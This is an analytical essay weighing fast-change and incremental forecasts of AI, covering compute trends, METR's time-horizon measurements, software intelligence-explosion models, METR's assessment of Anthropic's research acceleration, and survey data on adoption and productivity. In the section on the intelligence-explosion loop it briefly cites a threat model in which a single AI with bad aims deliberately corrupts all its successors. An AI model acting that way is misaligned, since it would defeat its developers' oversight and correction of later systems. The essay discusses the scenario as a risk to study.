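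The two extremes differ by 17 powers of ten, but if compute grows fivefold a year, it covers that range in about 24 years. As long as exponential growth continues, it turns an enormous uncertainty about requirements into a moderate uncertainty about dates, which is much of the method's appeal.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date from around 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In a dialogue published in November 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years for AI able to do practically any remote job. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, expected it in about four years, and Ege Erdil in about 40. All three knew the compute trends well, but their forecasts differed by up to a factor of ten, as Erdil later recalled on an Epoch AI podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett.

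One of Cotra's anchors, the number of operations a brain performs in 30 years, has already proved too low. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 500 times that number, but the model didn't bring about change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given this anchor little weight, but its failure shows how loosely biology constrains estimates of the computation needed.

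The report also defined the program it was forecasting as one capable enough to drive, by itself, a transition like the industrial revolution. Cotra's compute calculation gave a date for training such a program. The part of the conclusion that said the program would transform the economy was true by definition, and the report barely considered diffusion.

### METR's time horizons

Cotra now works at METR, whose measurements have largely replaced the brain as the reference point in these arguments. METR expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI six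 times on each task and fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h*, the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

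The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If *β* is 1 and the 50 percent horizon is ten hours, the same curve puts the 80 percent horizon at two and a half hours and the 99 percent horizon at about six minutes. The last figure is only an illustration, because METR can't measure 99 percent reliability directly, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern. The models of the time could do some tasks that took experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. METR thought this helped explain why models that beat people on many tests were still not much help with everyday work.

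That first study found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and found much faster growth in recent years. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Williams infers from that update a doubling time of three to four months since 2024, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months.

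| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days, or about 7 months | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, January estimate | 131 days | 7× |
| Since 2024, January estimate | 89 days | 17× |
| Since 2024, November update | About 3.6 months | 10× |

By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working year is 50 times as long, so reaching year-long tasks would take between five and six doublings. AI would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if each took seven. Extrapolations like this are why the chart so strongly influences expectations of fast change.

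The recent speed-up doesn't come from compute alone, since compute was growing quickly well before 2024. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time companies released the first reasoning models. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that work. This is easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Reinforcement learning also started with a small share of companies' compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share.

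### How reliable the trend is

METR itself has published most of the standard objections to its time-horizon measurements. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. Real work usually involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge picked up over months on the job, so a two-hour test task is better compared to what a new hire could do in two hours. Horizons also vary by domain, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

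Long tasks are a particular problem because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the January set and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. When the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

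The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the task set. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the human sample tiny and biased, which it treats as a sign of "how easily flawed research can win even expert assent".

Reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts where the person failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error wouldn't affect the growth rate if it multiplied every horizon by the same amount. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people,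 which would bias the trend, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

However, equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relationship, and found that tasks that take people two minutes are barely easier for an AI than tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed was within this easier range. By the same reasoning, the growth since models passed that range is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

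METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It doesn't fit an S-curve because the early part of one looks exponential, and small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the level at which the curve flattens. An incrementalist who expects an S-curve can agree with all of this, since the data so far can't show whether a ceiling is close, far away or absent.

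METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most projects that take people months require them to work together, which the tests don't include, so it isn't clear what such a horizon would mean.

### Judgement and everyday work

For the November update, METR tested AI models on work that is harder to score. It asked them to design new tests for its researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. But the models' test designs had improved. METR rated the best one, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. There are too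 few of these tasks to estimate a trend.

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their models perform on tasks that employees actually assign. At an 80 percent success rate, the models' time horizons on these tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

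This is the best evidence so far that the famous trend overstates what AI does in practice, though the comparison is rough. Naam inferred the METR figures from other benchmark scores, and employees may assign vague or impossible tasks that a person would fail too. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, everyday work would trail the tests by a year and a half at the recent pace, or by three years at the older one. The incremental view needs a delay of decades. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continued, it would undermine the extrapolation itself, but four months at one company is very little evidence.

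### Limits on money, chips and electricity

Incrementalists can also accept the whole compute trend but question how long anyone can pay for it. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Since chips also improved, its compute roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI was growing partly by taking a larger share, which it could do because its share was small, about 10 to 15 percent.

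That room will run out. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will hold about 80 percent within five years. They can then grow only as fast as the whole industry. Even with better chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it reached 1 percent in 2027 and doubled annually while the world economy stayed about the same size, it would take 8 percent of output in 2030 and 32 percent in 2032. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

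Growth from longer training runs is also near its limit. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, partly because a rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless companies used more chips to compensate.

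The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than training compute. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from a surge in 2023. Data centres add a further delay, since a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that the capacity of the largest site will slightly more than double each year. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but they would have to do this much more to keep training compute growing at its old pace.

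So a slowdown around 2030 is quite plausible, though Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall". Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could still improve the algorithms. People who expect fast change can add that the trend only has to last until AI is good enough. Four more years at the round figures would multiply effective compute 20,000-fold. AI might also raise the efficiency figure by doing the research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this may have begun.

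Recent financial evidence favours the fast-change view, at least for the next few years. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly approached $45 billion by May. In November the company raised about $81 billion in its stock-market flotation, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI expects its data centres to draw more than ten gigawatts in 2027. If they draw 12, its power supply will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, which is a little slower than before but still extremely fast. Epoch AI thinks the main trends will probably continue through 2030.

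If very capable AI mainly requires more effective compute, it is more likely to arrive in any given year of the late 2020s, while compute is growing rapidly, than in a typical year after the expected slowdown. Aschenbrenner summed this up as "this decade or bust". The reasoning implies that change will come either soon or at a much less predictable time, and that its absence by 2031 would be fairly strong evidence for longer timelines.

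### From capability to the economy

All of these trends measure inputs or capabilities, and none measures how hospitals, factories or customers use AI. METR itself says that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every eight-hour job. The compute argument can lead someone to expect very capable AI sooner, but it can't show how many years the economy would then take to change.

Professional forecasters who study compute disagree about this step. On the Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their median estimates of when American or world economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year. Barnett said 10 to 15 years and Erdil about 35. Erdil thought AI had improved quickly at skills that look impressive because few people have them, such as advanced mathematics. It had improved much more slowly at carrying out a plan and adapting it when something goes wrong, which nearly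 every job requires. He argued that automating mathematics would still leave perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks. AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he expected, had influenced his view the most. Revenue is a better guide here than test scores because it shows that customers are finding uses for the technology.

Barnett, the more bullish of the two, was only 70 to 80 percent sure that economic growth would exceed 30 percent a year, even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run.

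## The fast-change case from AI that speeds up AI research

Many forecasters base their dates on the growth of compute, but much of the fast-change camp expects progress to be faster than any extrapolation of that growth. They expect AI to take over AI research and produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. Economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco or on technology blogs centres on this feedback loop. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on growth does not include it.

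The argument also avoids the incrementalists' main objection, that most organisations adopt AI slowly, because the loop could run inside a few AI companies. So someone can think AI isn't very useful for office work and still expect fast change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

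Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons why the loop matters to people who worry about AI risk. AI's abilities might improve faster than safety research or society's understanding of them. Each new model might be so much stronger than the last that nobody could learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A company a few months ahead of its rivals might also become impossible to catch.

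### How the feedback works

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers. To isolate the effect of software, they ignore any growth in the supply of chips.

Progress would jump at first, because soon after such AI existed, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. After that, two effects would work against each other. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which would improve the software further. But improvements would also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

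The outcome depends on what researchers call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI ability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

If *r* is 0.7, doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. Each doubling therefore takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce has only doubled, so it takes 2.7/2, or 1.35, times as long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.78 times as much work as the last, and with twice the workforce it takes 0.89 times as long.

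If the first doubling takes three months, the series looks like this:

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Time if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | 4.0 months | 2.7 months |
| Third | 5.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Fourth | 7.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Fifth | 9.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Tenth | 43 months | 1.1 months |
| All ten together | 13 years | 19 months |

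At 0.7, the jump fades. By the fifth doubling, software is improving more slowly than before automation, when efficiency doubled about every eight months, according to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. At exactly 1, every doubling would take three months. At 1.2, progress keeps accelerating, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 27 months. That can't happen, so a real explosion would end as software approached the best the chips could run.

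The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. Two doublings take about seven months in one and just under six in the other, and measurement uncertainty could easily hide that difference.

### Estimates of the threshold

Davidson's range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, so it includes both progress that soon slows down and progress that speeds up sharply. The range is wide because nobody kept good records of either research effort or software efficiency. Epoch AI's estimates for particular kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1, with a chess program below it and image recognition above. *r* should also fall as software gets closer to its limits, and it might change once AI does the research instead of people.

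A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, combines *r* with guesses about the initial jump and about how much room software has left to improve. Davidson and his co-author estimate about a 60 percent chance of better software alone compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They measure those years at recent rates of progress, which include the contribution of extra compute. Although they take the explosion very seriously, they think its most dramatic versions are unlikely, and give only about a 20 percent chance to more than ten years of progress in less than one.

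### Experiments need computing power

In these calculations, the number of AI researchers multiplies on a fixed stock of chips. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, because a team has to train models to find out whether an idea works. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast researchers would then need half the original time to finish it. Experiments would be a weak link inside one company, like the weak links Jones expects across the economy.

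People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and abandon failures sooner. They could also learn more from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss. Another reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more tests of the same quality.

The last reply holds only if small tests are enough. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a few experiments near the size of its best model, however good its software is. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Researchers could readily make up for a shortage of compute in one version of their model, but not in the version that allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments. The data therefore support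 either side, depending on what counts as an experiment.

Even if the objection is right, it mostly rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Companies are still adding compute quickly, and automated researchers would use it. On this account, AI research could become several times faster and then be limited by compute growth, which may slow around 2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

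Until recently, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. If AI writes wordier code than people do, the true increase is smaller, and the number of lines doesn't measure whether the extra code was useful for research.

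METR then took a much closer look, studying Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

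On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that progress nearly doubled in speed only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

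Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Including unreleased models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that view much harder to defend. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of the company's earlier reports, to 1.9.

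METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

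Reasoning models could be an alternative explanation for the later speed-up, but only if companies have found ways to get gains from reinforcement learning even faster since the first of these models came out. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove an earlier acceleration, but companies released the first ones in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes much of their effect.

### What Anthropic redacted

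Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

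Mowshowitz infers that METR could publish only part of its case, the benchmark analysis, and that the redacted part is stronger. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters more to the argument than anything else it removed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers who suspect that experiments will become a bottleneck cannot check the analysis behind that finding.

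Anthropic's public and private accounts of the same evidence give different impressions of how much AI has sped up its research. In August the company publicly acknowledged a considerable speedup, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

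The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and hasn't seen the redacted material. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

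### Four steps that people run together

Narayanan replied to this kind of evidence before METR's assessment. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's chart of research automation, he argued that delegated tasks, automated processes, faster progress and an intelligence explosion are separate steps, and that showing one has happened does not establish the next.

An engineer who hands a programming task to an AI usually still decides what to build and whether the result is good, so a company can delegate most of its tasks without automating the process that connects them. Automating a process speeds up progress only if that process was holding progress back, so a team that spends most of its time waiting for experiments gains little from instant code. Faster progress becomes an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which in Eth and Davidson's model means an *r* above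 1.

METR's finding is evidence that progress sped up while people still ran much of Anthropic's research, so a company doesn't have to automate a whole process before the pace picks up. This weakens any incremental argument that AI's help with individual tasks won't improve results, at least on well-specified tasks. It is much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating, because METR's main figure compares average rates in two periods. That figure would be the same whether the pace had settled at twice the old rate or was still rising.

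Cotra's most alarming calculation is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But if the pace stayed at twice the old rate, three years would bring as much progress as six years did before, which is a lot but not an explosion.

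Lambert made a similar case in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He agreed that AI tools were abruptly changing research jobs and expected at least a year of rapid progress at the leading companies. But he thought friction in the research process would absorb much of the gain from each round of improvement, so self-improvement would not lead to a fast takeoff in capabilities. METR's finding fits his near-term forecast well but doesn't yet test whether friction will prevent a fast takeoff.

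### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on Smith's blog Noahpinion, he questions whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

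On a scale where the loop sustains itself at 1, Naam's estimate for today's loop is 0.1 to 0.2. Davidson's central figure for *r* is 1.2. The gap is so large mainly because the two figures measure different things. Davidson's *r* covers the step from research effort to software efficiency and assumes that more efficient software means proportionally more research. Naam argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step. In his view, large gains on technical measures bring much smaller gains in what AI can do, real research is harder than benchmarks, and ideas become harder to find. He also thinks that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, to keep up the present pace.

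Moderate losses at several stages can make a feedback loop very weak. In a hypothetical loop, research effort improves efficiency, efficiency improves ability, and ability improves research. If each doubling at one stage yields only half a doubling at the next, the strength of the whole loop is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which is far below 1.

The obvious reply is that an AI company can get more research done without a cleverer AI. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many copies of the same AI, which avoids the losses in turning efficiency into ability. Naam addressed this reply three weeks later in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that running more agents in parallel helps a company solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. The gains on hard problems often shrink very quickly and may stop.

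This is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides. If a million copies of a good researcher are worth little more than a thousand, automation gives AI research a one-time push. If the copies can divide hard problems among themselves, the loop's strength could be close to Davidson's estimate. The evidence on parallel agents comes from current models, and Naam says there is less of it than he would like. Better models may also work together better, so today's diminishing returns are a weak guide to returns in 2028.

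Another part of Naam's case is now out of date. In September he wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment, six weeks later, is one. He could fairly answer that it shows one company speeding up, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and that a loop far too weak to sustain itself could still produce a noticeable speedup. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same.

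Someone can reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect fast change. Erdil and Besiroglu expected explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Naam's post, Smith calls himself agnostic about an explosion but thinks AI is improving so quickly that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Most respondents thought this unlikely, but even 8 percent is high for an event that might leave governments very little time to react.

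METR's later finding makes both figures look low. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company is halfway to a threefold speed-up with at least two years to go, and a factor of three is already within METR's plausible range. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers would justify a smaller revision, because it puts the field only a fifth of the way there. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose dates have since been revised.

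## How far AI has spread and what it has changed so far

Faster research at AI companies changes the wider economy only when people use the resulting models and get more or different work done. By autumn 2026, most working-age Americans were using generative AI, but only for about a twentieth of their working hours. About a quarter of American firms said they used AI, and few firms had changed how many people they employed because of it. Each side can cite an accurate figure that seems to support its view, so it helps to look at users, hours, firms and economic effects separately.

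### Users and hours

The most detailed American figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming produce from a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of adults in that age group used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of those with jobs used it for work. Across all workers, people used it during 5.3 percent of working hours and saved an estimated 2.1 percent of working hours. The average worker who used it spent about five hours of a 40-hour week using it and saved about two hours.

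These figures are lower than the spring ones. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported that 45.2 percent of workers used AI in May, for 6.3 percent of working hours. The drop may reflect summer holidays or sampling (each wave has around 4,500 respondents), but it does not support the idea that use at work is surging.

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the same survey, shows that time savings rose steadily from 1.62 percent of working hours in early 2025 to 2.16 percent a year later, an increase of one third. At the recent pace measured by METR, the length of software tasks AI can finish grows about tenfold in a year. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but so far AI's abilities have improved much faster than the benefits workers report, as the incremental view predicts.

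*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that 55 percent of workers didn't use AI regularly. The 9 percent who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations, but fewer than half of the workers in most of them do. It isn't clear how many of the workers who don't use AI have jobs it can't help with much and how many just haven't learned to use it.

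Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure, because people increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents, which work through many steps on their own. Anthropic's June Economic Index (2026) found that writing a blog post or article with Claude takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A survey that asks people how long they use AI would miss most of those hours.

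Over a third of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But about 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

### The comparison with computers and the internet

According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. It also spread faster than the internet, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming. Two years after opening to commercial traffic, the internet had reached about 20 percent of adults, roughly half the share generative AI reached in the same time.

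The comparison leaves out the cost of adoption. In 1981 a personal computer cost well over $1,000, and an employer who bought one for the office had to find it a desk and train someone to use it. A chatbot is free to try and runs on devices that people already own, so AI has spread quickly partly because computers and the internet spread first. Buying a computer in 1981 was also a commitment to using it, while a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as an adopter. The same adoption rate therefore reflects less commitment for AI.

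### Firms

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7 percent said in September 2023 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10 percent said so by late 2025. The Bureau then started asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. The new wording caused that jump, so a chart that joins the two series wrongly shows a surge in AI use.

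Under the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Census figures. After an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again and began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

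On a logistic adoption curve, the rise over those 11 months implies a growth parameter of about 0.5 a year, compared with about 0.15 for factory electrification. If AI stayed on this curve, half of firms would use it by early 2029 and 90 percent by mid-2033. That is quick by historical standards, but the comparison favors AI because a firm counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the past two weeks, while the electrification figures measure the share of factories' power from electric motors. The 5.3 percent of working hours is a closer equivalent.

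Firms have also predicted their own AI adoption fairly well, which suggests steady planning rather than a sudden rush. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use in June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). Actual use over the following months was about 21 to 25 percent.

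Other estimates are much higher, mostly because they measure different things. The Census figure gives a five-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent used AI by October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that more than half of the businesses in its payment data paid for an AI product in September. Those data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are probably keener on new software than most businesses. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves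 used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

Some workers seem to have started using AI before their employers did. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work at the end of 2025. Even if every employee of every AI-using firm in the Census survey had used it, the share would have been about 32 percent. The surveys don't cover exactly the same people, but the gap supports the AI Futures Project's point that individuals can start using a chatbot without waiting for an institution to buy one.

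### Effects on output

If workers put all the time they save into equally valuable work, saving 2.1 percent of hours would raise output per hour by about 2.1 percent. The savings grew by about half a percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026, so AI would have added roughly that much to productivity growth over the year. Two other estimates are similar. Vistage cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI had raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent between ChatGPT's release and early 2025. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, though nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years.

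Half a percentage point of extra growth a year is a lot for one technology, slightly more than steam's peak contribution to British growth. It is several times Acemoglu's estimate for AI, though he measures a narrower kind of productivity. But it is a tiny fraction of what explosive growth would require.

Estimates of the time AI saves depend heavily on people's own judgement, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Workers may also spend the time they save on longer breaks instead of more work. On the other hand, the estimates leave out improvements in the quality of work, and work that nobody would have done without AI.

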